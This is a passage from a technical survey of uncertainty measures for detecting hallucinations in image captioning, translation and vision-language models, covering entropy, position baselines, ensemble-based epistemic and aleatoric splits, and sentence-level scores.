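| InternVL2-8B | 64.3 | 65.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Average | 70.3 | 71.9 | 80.5 |

Entropy and log-probability are clearly better than guessing for every model, so Xiao and Wang's finding carries over to much larger systems. But a detector that uses only a word's position does better in every row. Chen and colleagues also tested five detectors that use a model's attention or internal representations. The best averaged 81.3, barely ahead of the position-only detector.

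Normalised position cannot be computed while the model is still generating the caption, because its length is not yet known. The plain token count does not require the length and still averaged 79.7.

The gap is smaller on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare errors better. AUPRC summarises what share of flagged objects are really hallucinated as the detector flags more objects. Random guessing would score the hallucination rate, which averaged 21.4% here. Entropy averaged 42.2 and normalised position 49.0. For Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, two of the more recent models, entropy and position were nearly equal.

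Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why words late in a caption are more likely to be hallucinated. A model may infer further objects from those it has already named. It may also describe large, obvious things first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later. To test how far the position score depends on this order, they asked the models to begin with the smallest and least obvious things. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption, and position no longer predicted them better than entropy or log-probability did.

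Position's advantage also shrank on Objects365, a second collection of photographs. The average AUROC there was 66.5 for normalised position, 64.4 for entropy and 63.9 for log-probability. So position detects hallucinations well in ordinary captions of ordinary photographs, but much of its success comes from the order in which models usually describe things.

Entropy and position are only weakly correlated, so entropy does more than reflect where an object appears in the caption. Chen and colleagues checked this by taking objects from the fifth sentence onwards, deleting all the sentences before the one that names the object, and scoring the object again. Its position score fell, but its entropy and log-probability scores stayed the same or rose. A higher score means the object looks more likely to be hallucinated.

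They then replaced the deleted sentences with filler that would suit any photograph, such as a remark about balanced composition. This helped them separate the effect of shortening the text from the effect of losing content. For log-probability, each accounted for roughly half of the rise. Their explanation is that both measures partly reflect how well a word fits the text before it. The word "sink" is more probable after three sentences about a kitchen, whether or not the photograph shows a sink.

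### Hallucinations that survive a blank image

If a false word can have low entropy because it fits the text, entropy should be worst at detecting hallucinations that come from the text. To separate these from other hallucinations, Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, gave the model the caption it had written, and checked the model's prediction at each hallucinated object.

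Suppose the caption is "a vase filled with flowers sitting on top of a table" and the photograph shows no table. If the model still predicts "table" from only the grey image and the preceding words, those words were enough to produce the error, and Chen and colleagues call the hallucination language-based. If the prediction changes, they call it image-sensitive. The non-existent cake in the caption about the woman with the cup would probably count as image-sensitive, since little except the candles suggested a cake.

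On language-based hallucinations from LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal detectors beat entropy and log-probability by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC (on a scale from 0 to 1). On image-sensitive hallucinations, entropy and log-probability matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, entropy and log-probability outperformed all five internal detectors.

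The test partly explains this split. It counts a hallucination as language-based only if the preceding words already make it the model's top prediction. Such words tend to have high probability and low entropy, so the test selects many of the cases in which entropy should fail to flag a hallucination. The result is still useful because it shows that these cases occur in ordinary captions and that a detector using other signals can catch more of them.

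The image-sensitive group may include some language-based errors. Chen and colleagues accept that a plain grey rectangle may change some predictions just because it is so unlike the photographs a model normally receives. The opposite mistake is less likely, since a model that repeats a word without the photograph can hardly have needed the photograph.

Chen and colleagues also calculated every detector's score with the grey image in place of the photograph, keeping the original captions and labels. A detector that depends on the photograph should fail without it. Entropy and log-probability fell to the level of guessing or below. Two detectors based on attention hardly changed for the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so much of their success must have come from something other than the photograph. Chen and colleagues had already found that these two detectors follow position closely. Entropy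 scores lower than they do on the standard test, but it responds to what the image contains.

Detectors that fail on different words should work better together. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the position score, then added the other detectors in groups, with entropy and log-probability last. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding these two raised the AUPRC from 0.66 to 0.71, and the full classifier had an AUROC of 0.89. Entropy and log-probability helped mainly with the two LLaVA models, which date from 2023, and added little for newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

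These models have at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The labels can also be wrong. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination when a model writes that an empty park would be a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon.

### The first wrong token and the ones after it

Chen and colleagues scored only the first token of each object. This choice matters because a hallucination often spans several tokens with different levels of uncertainty.

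Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this in text written from documents and data. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions by language models in which annotators have marked each hallucinated passage. They took the texts by four models, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, and recomputed the probabilities at every token. Each model's texts contained between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

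They tested entropy, perplexity (based on log-probability) and several simpler quantities. For each position in a hallucinated passage, they measured how well each signal separated the tokens at that position from non-hallucinated tokens. At the first token, entropy and perplexity had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for all four models. From the second token on, every signal had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5, so the signals were almost useless for most of a typical hallucination.

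A model can give a hallucinated word a high probability because each prediction depends on the words it has already written. Suppose a document says that a mayor grew up in Chicago, and a summarizer writes "grew up in Los Angeles". To use invented numbers, the model might give "Los" a probability of 0.3, because several cities could come next, and then give "Angeles" a probability of 0.99, because "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los". The second prediction is excellent as a prediction of text, but the model makes it after it has already chosen the wrong city.

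After "grew up in Los", nearly all the probability falls on unsupported tokens, so by Xiao and Wang's formula the probability of hallucinating at that step is close to 1, even though the entropy is close to 0.

In the same example, the negative log-probability is 1.20 at "Los" and 0.01 at "Angeles", so a detector that averages over the passage gets 0.61. If five more tokens follow with a probability of 0.99 each, the average falls to 0.18, although the passage is still just as false. A detector that uses the highest value would still get 1.20.

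Snel and Oh's comparison probably overstates somewhat how well uncertainty at the first token signals hallucination. Their non-hallucinated tokens include commas, prepositions and the second halves of names, all of which are easy to predict. Hallucinations usually start where new information starts, and correct text is also harder to predict there. The model might have given "Chicago" a probability of only 0.4. A stricter test would compare the first token of a false detail with the first token of a true one.

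Snel and Oh also found that results for the first token were good on average but varied greatly between responses, so a threshold that works for one summary may fail for another.

### Correcting token uncertainty with the image

A model can be certain of a word because of the photograph or because of the text, so one remedy is to measure how much each prediction depends on the photograph. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They began by running several models with and without the image and comparing the internal representations. The image changed these representations more when the answer was correct and confident than when it was wrong and uncertain.

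They measure the dependence of each token on the image in two ways. One compares the model's predictions for that token with and without the image, and gives a higher value the more they differ. The other adds up how much of the model's attention goes to the image. They scale both values so that each sums to 1 over the answer, and combine them into a weight $w_t$ for each token. The uncertainty of the answer is then the weighted sum of the token entropies:

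$$U = \sum_{t} w_t \, H_t$$

In an answer such as "The man is holding a racquet", the word "racquet" would normally depend on the image much more than "is" does. Its entropy therefore gets more weight than any uncertainty about the phrasing.

Hoche and colleagues tested the method on seven models and four sets of questions, with a language model judging which answers were correct. On OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.627 with plain entropy to 0.653. On VQARAD, which asks about medical scans, it rose from 0.642 to 0.684. These gains are modest, but the weighting added little time, taking 1.37 seconds per question compared with 1.01 for plain entropy. Semantic entropy, which needs several sampled answers, took 4.69 seconds and scored 0.664 on OKVQA and 0.652 on VQARAD.

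Hoche and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each model and question set in these tests, but most of the gain remained when they used a single setting per model. They also split the tokens of each answer into the half that depended more on the image and the half that depended less. The entropy of the more image-dependent half better predicted whether the answer was right.

However, the method does not solve language-based hallucination. Hoche and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blue orange. A model asked for its colour may confidently answer "orange", relying on what it has learned about oranges. The method only reweights the entropy of each token, so if every token in the answer has near-zero entropy, the weighted sum is also near zero and the answer looks safe. To catch this error, a detector would have to treat weak dependence on the image as a warning in itself,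 but this method gives such tokens less weight.

The tests also concern whole answers, most of them presumably short, so they do not show whether the same weights would pick out a hallucinated word in a long caption.

Entropy also needs correcting for temperature, a setting that controls how sharply a decoder favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature $T$, the decoder raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so $T = 1$ changes nothing. At $T = 0.1$, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with 0.98 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09 nats. Developers often use low temperatures to get stable answers, so entropy measured on the resulting distribution can understate the model's uncertainty.

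Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the effect on twelve vision-language models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. When the models answered questions at a temperature of 0.1, the highest token entropy in each short answer detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62. Measuring entropy in a second answer, generated at a temperature of 1, raised the AUROC to 0.75. The best method they tried reached 0.76 but took more than five times as much computation.

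On long answers, the higher temperature made almost no difference. The AUROC was 0.56 at the low temperature and 0.57 at the high one, which is little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues seem to have had more success with entropy in detailed captions, obtaining an average of 71.9, but they judged one object at a time, at the token where the model named it. Seifi and colleagues assigned a single value to each answer and judged whether the whole answer was correct. A long answer contains many tokens that may be uncertain for harmless reasons. It can also be wrong because it leaves something out, and then there is no token at which to measure the error.

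## Uncertainty in the task and uncertainty in the model

A captioner that splits its probability evenly between "bike" and "bicycle" has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between "bicycle" and "motorcycle" because it can't distinguish the two vehicles. One model's entropy does not separate these cases, but comparing several models sometimes does. Suppose ten captioners are trained independently on the same captions. If all ten split evenly between "bike" and "bicycle", the task allows both words. If five assign nearly all their probability to "bicycle" and the other five to "motorcycle", the training captions were not enough to determine the right word, and at least half of the models are wrong.

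Researchers call the shared uncertainty over "bike" and "bicycle" aleatoric (related to chance) and the uncertainty that appears as disagreement epistemic (related to knowledge). Malinin and Gales call them data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, since further captions would only confirm that people use both words. If hallucinations come from what a model has not learned, epistemic uncertainty should predict them better, a hypothesis that Xiao and Wang tested.

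### Splitting the entropy

Suppose $M$ models receive the same context and give the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the next token. Write $\bar p$ for their average. Total uncertainty is the entropy of this average. Since $\bar p$ is a sum over models, its entropy is one too:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{v} \bar p(v) \ln \bar p(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( -\sum_{v} p_m(v) \ln \bar p(v) \Big)$$

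Now write $\ln \bar p(v)$ as $\ln p_m(v)$ minus $\ln \frac{p_m(v)}{\bar p(v)}$. The sum separates into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{v} p_m(v)\ln\frac{p_m(v)}{\bar p(v)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic part is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's prediction and the averaged one. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the models agree. In practice, a program computes it by subtracting the average entropy from the total uncertainty.

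Epistemic uncertainty measured this way is also the mutual information between the next token and the choice of model, which is the average amount of information the token gives about which model produced it. A choice among $M$ models contains at most $\ln M$ nats, so the measured epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed about 1.10 nats with three models or 2.30 nats with ten.

Xiao and Wang illustrate the split with three models and a vocabulary of three tokens:

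| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model gives every token one third | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each model gives a different token 0.98 and the others 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Both rows have the same averaged prediction, one third for each token, and therefore the same total uncertainty. In the first row, every model's prediction is uncertain, whereas in the second, each model's prediction is nearly certain and the uncertainty comes almost entirely from disagreement between the models. Anyone running only one model from the second row would see an entropy of 0.11 nats and conclude that the prediction was safe.

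This calculation uses the source only as an input to the models. If all three gave 0.98 to the same unsupported token, the total uncertainty would be 0.11 and the epistemic part zero. Disagreement can also be harmless, for example if one captioner strongly prefers "bike" and another "bicycle". Such disagreement should become rarer with more training data, because all the models learn the same word proportions from the same captions.

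### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). When the ensemble writes a caption, every copy receives the same photograph and the same words so far, and computes its own distribution over the next token. The ensemble averages these distributions and calculates the uncertainties. The decoder picks a token using the average, and every copy continues from that token.

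Copies of a model trained from different random starts should agree wherever the training data determine the answer. Where the data don't, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and the random start influences which one training reaches. These settings can give very different predictions for an unfamiliar input. In Bayesian terms, each copy is a sample from the range of models still plausible given the data, although a handful of copies represents that range only roughly.

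Training and running five copies takes five times as much computation. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units in the network at each step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same input through the model, say, ten times. Different units are off each time, so the ten predictions differ and can stand in for the predictions of ten models.

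This still requires ten runs for every input. All ten versions also come from one training run, so they may share mistakes that a separate training run would have avoided. Malinin and Gales chose deep ensembles because earlier comparisons had found them consistently better than other kinds of ensemble with far more members.

### Weak correlations in captions

Xiao and Wang used deep ensembles to split the uncertainty of their four captioning models. They then calculated how strongly each part correlated with hallucination, scoring a word as 1 if the model had hallucinated it and 0 if not:

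| Model | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Att2In | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| BUTD | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Epistemic uncertainty has the higher correlation in every row, but Xiao and Wang call both correlations weak. Epistemic uncertainty accounts for 7% to 13% of the variation (the square of the correlation), and aleatoric uncertainty for 2% to 9%. For FC, the two correlations differ by only about 0.01, which could easily be chance. The difference is largest for Transformer, the most modern of the four designs, but Transformer also has the lowest correlations overall.

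These figures somewhat understate how useful the signal could be, because even a good detector correlates only modestly with a rare outcome. Suppose 10% of the words are hallucinated, and the uncertainty scores of hallucinated and non-hallucinated words follow bell curves of equal width. A correlation of 0.29 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

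The comparison also leaves out total uncertainty. It supports the claim that disagreement between the models is more informative than their average entropy, but it doesn't show that splitting total uncertainty into these two parts is better than using the total. Malinin and Gales did test this on translation.

### Ten translation models

Malinin and Gales trained ten large translation models from English to German and ten from English to French, mainly to compare measures of uncertainty for whole sentences. The ensemble of ten models for each language pair translated slightly better than its individual members. The English–German ensemble scored 30.1 BLEU, compared with an average of 28.8 for a single model.

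The formulas for a single token extend to sentences in principle, by summing over every possible translation instead of every possible token. There are too many translations to do this, so Malinin and Gales approximate. One estimate of total uncertainty averages the token entropies along the translation that beam search finds. Another averages the negative log probabilities of the tokens in that translation.

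For epistemic uncertainty, they used mutual information and a new measure, reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence:

$$\text{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{v} \bar p(v)\ln\frac{\bar p(v)}{p_m(v)}$$

Mutual information weights each token by the probability that the individual model gives it, while reverse mutual information uses the ensemble's average probability. Reverse mutual information therefore becomes very large when one model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the others. In Xiao and Wang's example of disagreement, mutual information is 0.99 and reverse mutual information is 1.98. If each model were more certain, giving 0.998 to its most likely token and 0.001 to each of the others, mutual information would rise only to 1.08, close to its limit of 1.10. Reverse mutual information would rise to 3.51, and it has no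 upper limit.

Reverse mutual information is also more practical to estimate, because it needs only translations sampled from the combined ensemble. A proper estimate of sentence-level mutual information requires sampling translations from each model separately. Reverse mutual information is estimated by subtracting the log-probability each member gives a translation from the log-probability the ensemble gives it, then averaging the differences. Unlike mutual information, however, it does not add up with the aleatoric part to give the total uncertainty.

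#### Finding poor translations

To test how well each measure identified poor translations, Malinin and Gales ranked the ensemble's translations from most to least uncertain. They then replaced the translations with human references in that order and recorded how quickly the average sentence BLEU rose. They summarized this rise as a rejection ratio, which is 100 if the ranking matches translation quality perfectly and 0 if it is no better than random.

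For English–German, total uncertainty based on the chosen tokens had a rejection ratio of 45.8, compared with 28.9 for the best epistemic measure. For English–French, the figures were 39.0 and 32.4. Total uncertainty also did best on three sets of speech recordings, by smaller margins.

Much of the gap in these results, which seem to contradict Xiao and Wang, comes from how Malinin and Gales estimated total uncertainty. When they estimated it from token entropies, its rejection ratio for English–German was 28.1, nearly the same as the 27.3 for mutual information. For English–French, it was 25.9, below the 29.8 for mutual information. So the advantage came from using the probabilities of the words the ensemble actually wrote. Malinin and Gales explain that the probabilities of other words add irrelevant information, especially in translation, where many alternatives are acceptable.

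BLEU is also a poor indicator of faithfulness. The experiment compares how well the measures predict similarity to a reference, which Malinin and Gales accept is only a rough stand-in for quality.

#### Recognising unfamiliar input

The ranking changed when the task was to tell ordinary input from unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales mixed the usual English news sentences with four kinds of text that the English–German models had not been trained to translate: transcripts of audiobooks, English sentences with their tokens in random order, French sentences and German sentences. The table gives the AUROC of each measure in percent, using the five best translations of each sentence:

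| Unfamiliar input | Total, from token entropies | Total, from chosen tokens | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 66.0 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Shuffled English | 82.9 | 82.7 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| French | 27.1 | 21.7 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| German | 40.8 | 34.9 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

Disagreement identified shuffled English almost perfectly. On audiobook transcripts, where the language is intact and only the style and subject change, the best measure of epistemic uncertainty was only slightly better than the best measure of total uncertainty.

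Total uncertainty was much worse than guessing at telling French input from English. An AUROC of 21.7 means that in almost four out of five pairs, the French sentence had lower uncertainty than the English one. Malinin and Gales inspected the output and found that the ensemble was confidently copying the French words instead of translating them. Once a model has started to copy, the next token is easy to predict, since it is the next token of the source.

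All ten models tended to copy, but their probabilities differed more for copied text than for normal translations. Reverse mutual information detected these differences, and including competing translations helped somewhat. Its AUROC on French was 70.9 with only the best translation and 79.6 with the best five, after Malinin and Gales gave more weight to the less probable ones.

This is the clearest case in which a confident failure can be detected from disagreement but not from total uncertainty. But a French sentence copied into the output is probably not a hallucination under a source-based definition, because it adds nothing to the source. The experiment supports using epistemic measures to detect unfamiliar input, which makes hallucination more likely but not certain. In the study by Müller, Rios and Sennrich, most translations of unfamiliar text were not hallucinations.

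#### Dutch input to a German model

In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) ran a similar test with Monte Carlo dropout (this is Tim Xiao, not the Yijun Xiao of Xiao and Wang). They trained a model on 4.6 million German-English sentence pairs, then gave it Dutch. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the input looks plausible to someone who speaks neither language.

BLEUVar, the measure from Xiao and colleagues, compares finished translations instead of probabilities. The model translates the sentence ten times, with different units switched off each time. The BLEU score between each pair of translations is subtracted from 1 and squared, and the results are combined over all pairs. Ten identical translations give zero, and ten with nothing in common give the maximum, 10,000 on their scale.

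A Dutch sentence saying that debtor countries would regain their competitiveness scored 8,617. One run began with "debitenlands" that had to compete, another with something "competitive in terms of law", and a third with "At the time of its independence". All three then broke down into repeated fragments such as "bankrbankrbankr". Unlike copied French, these outputs contain invented content, so they are closer to the hallucinations that translation researchers describe.

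On a mix of 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences, BLEUVar separated the two languages into nearly distinct groups. The usual beam-search score did much worse. Sentence length did not explain the result, because even the shortest translations from Dutch averaged 4,772 on BLEUVar, compared with 2,794 for the longest translations from German.

But when the training set was large and the test sentences came from the same domain, the ordinary beam score was as good as the dropout measures or slightly better. The dropout measures did better with much smaller training sets, of 50,000 to 133,000 pairs. This is what one would expect if they measure lack of knowledge, since a model with plenty of relevant data has little left to learn.

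BLEUVar does not isolate epistemic uncertainty cleanly. If two correct translations are almost equally probable, switching off a few units may change which one beam search picks, and BLEUVar counts the difference in wording as disagreement. Xiao and colleagues also concede that their kind of approximation tends to underestimate uncertainty, so BLEUVar may miss some unfamiliar sentences.

### Can one kind of uncertainty explain every cause?

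Xiao and Wang proposed that predictive uncertainty is the common theme in three earlier explanations of hallucination: unfamiliar input, mismatched training references and reliance on language patterns. The experiments on French and Dutch support the idea for unfamiliar input, but the link is less regular than Xiao and Wang suggest.

Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, tested an ensemble of five English–German models on three kinds of unfamiliar English. Epistemic uncertainty distinguished medical text from ordinary news with an AUROC of 61.9, while total uncertainty was no better than guessing, at 48.0. On noisy Reddit comments, the two were almost equal, at 63.7 and 64.5. On specialised Wikipedia articles, both were worse than guessing, at 44.0 and 30.1, so the ensemble was typically more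 confident about these articles than about the news.

Fathullah and colleagues suggest that sentence length is partly the cause. Their models became more confident as a translation went on, so longer sentences had lower average uncertainty, and the medical and Wikipedia texts had longer sentences than the news. A larger English–Russian ensemble, trained on 58 million sentence pairs, did better on the Wikipedia articles, with an AUROC of 60.3 for epistemic uncertainty, but scored only 53.2 on medical text. Measurable disagreement among the models evidently depends on the text, the language pair and the training data, as well as on how unfamiliar the input is.

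Mismatched references are a more serious problem. They can increase epistemic uncertainty, because inconsistent examples are harder to learn from and each copy of the model may learn something different from them. But the model can also learn a mismatch that follows a pattern. Suppose 99% of the restaurant descriptions in a training set call the restaurant family-friendly, whether or not the data mention families. Every copy will learn to add the phrase with a probability of about 0.99. The total uncertainty at that point is 0.06 nats and the epistemic part is close to zero, although the phrase is often a hallucination.

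Suppose instead that the references add unsupported details at random, choosing equally among 20 possibilities. With enough data, every copy learns to spread its probability over all 20. The entropy is then 3.0 nats, almost all of it aleatoric because the copies predict nearly the same distribution. Total entropy is therefore a more useful warning here than its epistemic part, which is close to zero. Aleatoric uncertainty can thus signal a risk of hallucination, although it is commonly treated as harmless. The models learn unsupported details as part of the natural variation in how people write.

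Reliance on language patterns creates a similar problem. If the training captions lead one captioner to name a table that isn't in the photograph, they may well lead all ten to name it. Different random starts produce disagreement only where the training data don't strongly favor one prediction, and in this case the data strongly favor "table".

Comparing the members of an ensemble with each other cannot detect an error they all share, which is a bias of the whole ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) divides a model's expected loss into a bias term, which depends on external truth, and separate variance and entropy terms, which correspond to the usual uncertainties. Calculating the bias requires knowing the right answer, which for a captioner means checking the photograph.

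So epistemic uncertainty can reasonably explain hallucinations that come from missing knowledge, but not those that come from patterns the model learned from consistent training data. Its weak correlations with hallucination in captioning, where language patterns are a leading cause, are consistent with this, though other factors could also explain them.

### Criticism of the distinction

The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is easy to state for "bike" and "motorcycle", but researchers disagree about how to define it in general. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that has ruled out every probability of "yes" except 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if the term means how many possibilities remain.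 Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, and by that measure the example has no definite answer.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple for its task. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, more data will never remove the error. Some researchers therefore count it as aleatoric, while others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

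Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticise the entropy formula. Strictly, irreducible uncertainty is what would remain after a model had learned from unlimited data. The average entropy of models trained on limited data is only an estimate of that amount, and they argue that it can be highly inaccurate. In Xiao and Wang's first example, three models that have learned nothing could make the same predictions, giving every token a probability of one third. The formula would then attribute 1.10 nats to the task and none to the models' ignorance, even though all of the uncertainty could come from their ignorance.

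The two estimates may also be strongly correlated in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods, including a deep ensemble trained to classify images. At that level, the two estimates rank inputs in nearly the same order, so either could be used in place of the other.

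Translation seems to be different in at least some cases. French input produced higher mutual information than ordinary English but much lower total uncertainty, so epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty do not always rise and fall together. Fathullah and colleagues also contrast their results with recent work on image classification, where epistemic uncertainty did not help detect unfamiliar data. Text has more aleatoric uncertainty because many outputs are acceptable, so there may be more to gain from removing it from the total.

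Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction does not hold for chatbots. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. This uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country the person means. A translator has a milder version of this problem with "my friend", because the previous paragraph might reveal whether the friend is a man or a woman. Conditional generation usually fixes the source in advance, which avoids much of the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are still useful for conveying a rough idea, provided researchers say exactly what they are measuring and why.

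Other recent work on large language models also argues that two categories are too few. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the traditional scheme "too crude". *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces it with four dimensions: the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters and the variation between sampled outputs. It adds that each dimension may mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of an averaged prediction always splits into the same two terms, so these objections are about whether the terms are correctly labelled aleatoric and epistemic. A detector can work even if that question isn't settled.

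### Estimates without a full ensemble

Computing the split is a more immediate obstacle. Liang and colleagues note that it requires a distribution over model parameters, which in large language models are extremely numerous and often inaccessible. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) describes both standard methods as unworkable at this scale, because ensembles require too many resources and Monte Carlo dropout needs dropout layers that the models may lack.

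Fathullah and colleagues reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble by training a single model to imitate it. An ordinary imitator learns only the ensemble's average prediction, which loses all information about disagreement, so they train theirs to learn how much the members differ as well. For each token, it predicts the centre and spread of the ensemble's logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. They then draw sets of logits from this distribution, convert each set to probabilities and apply the usual uncertainty formulas, as if each set came from a separate model.

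For English–German, the imitator had 78 million parameters, compared with 305 million for the five-model ensemble. It translated just as well and was better at detecting unfamiliar input. On medical text, its epistemic uncertainty reached an AUROC of 73.1, compared with 61.9 for the deep ensemble. One reason may be that its total uncertainty hardly varied with sentence length. On the specialised Wikipedia articles, its AUROC was only 48.8.

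A model that imitates an ensemble needs the ensemble to be trained first, but its members don't need separate training runs. Fathullah and colleagues mostly used snapshot ensembles, whose members are versions of a single model saved at different points in one training run. Five snapshots took 1.5 times as long to train as one model, and detected unfamiliar text about as well as five separately trained models did.

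#### Uncertainty about the photograph

The vision encoder in a vision-language model usually has fewer than a billion parameters, which makes it small enough for the standard methods. It converts a photograph into visual tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image, and the language model reads these tokens along with the text. Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* that earlier work overlooked uncertainty in the encoder as a cause of hallucination.

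Researchers in one study ran an image encoder 1,000 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout and measured how much each visual token varied. They then grouped the tokens by uncertainty. Groups with higher uncertainty were associated with more hallucinated objects in the descriptions, as measured by CHAIR. The trend was statistically significant, but comparing group averages does not show how well uncertainty predicts hallucination in a single description.

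A thousand runs per image are impractical, so Seo and colleagues devised a substitute. Their method adds faint noise to the image and adjusts the noise over 100 steps to change the encoder's output as much as possible. Tokens that shift a lot in the encoder's early layers count as uncertain. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the size of this shift is related to an upper bound on the token's uncertainty. In practice, their method closely matched the results of Monte Carlo dropout in about a fifth of the time.

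They then masked the uncertain tokens in the encoder's middle layers to reduce their influence. Both the measured uncertainty and the rate of hallucinated objects fell, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. The method also worked alongside other techniques for reducing hallucination. However, it concerns only what the encoder extracts from the photograph. If a language model adds a table because tables usually stand under vases, the visual tokens may still be stable.

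In *From Uncertainty to Trust*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measure the uncertainty of visual tokens without repeated runs. They apply the language model's output layer to each visual token to get a distribution over words. They average these distributions over the whole image and call the KL divergence of each token's distribution from the average its epistemic uncertainty. During decoding, the method hides different sets of high-uncertainty tokens and chooses the next word by a vote among the resulting predictions.

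The algebra is the same as for an ensemble, with patches of one image in place of separate models, but the meaning is different. Disagreement between models trained on the same data suggests missing knowledge because they ought to agree, whereas patches of a photograph ought to differ because they show different things. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a patch that the model associates with "Berlin" has high epistemic uncertainty, and one associated with "the" has low epistemic uncertainty. They interpret the high values as a sign that a patch is informative. A patch can be informative and still easy for the model to recognise, so its epistemic uncertainty should not be read as a measure of missing knowledge.

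## Confidence over a whole sentence

A translation service has to decide whether to show a sentence as it is, translate it again or pass it to a human translator. It needs one score for the sentence, but the model gives a probability for every token. Most systems take an average. For an output of $k$ tokens, the two usual scores are

$$\text{sequence log-probability} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p(y_i \mid c_i), \qquad \text{mean entropy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(y_i \mid c_i)$$

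Another kind of score, like BLEUVar, measures how closely several dropout translations of the same sentence resemble one another.

### What averaging hides

Suppose a translation has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.95 and one with a probability of 0.05. Its sequence log-probability, averaged over its tokens, is −0.20. A translation whose twenty tokens all have a probability of 0.82 gets the same score. The first might be accurate except for an invented name, while the second might contain no mistakes, only places where a different wording would have done almost as well.

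A longer sentence weakens the signal, as a longer hallucinated passage does. If a sentence contains the improbable token and ninety-nine others, its score is −0.08, close to the −0.05 of a sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.95.

The lowest token probability would distinguish the two translations, and so would the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, which is 0.64 for one and zero for the other. But correct translations also contain rare words, and a long sentence is more likely to include one, so these measures produce false alarms. Comparing dropout outputs can miss uncertainty about a single name, because ten translations that differ only in that name are still nearly identical.

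Averages should therefore work best on outputs that are wrong throughout, such as the translation about friendly hotel staff that was unrelated to its source, and worst on a sentence with a single false detail.

### Table descriptions at three levels of uncertainty

Xiao and Wang tested mean entropy on ToTTo, the dataset of Wikipedia tables with highlighted cells. They trained a recurrent network on it, generated a sentence for each of the 7,700 tables in the validation set, and compared the 5% of sentences with the highest mean entropy, the middle 5% and the lowest 5%:

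| Mean entropy (nats) | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU | Less informative than the reference | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83–3.74 | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 | 79.4% | 4.7% |
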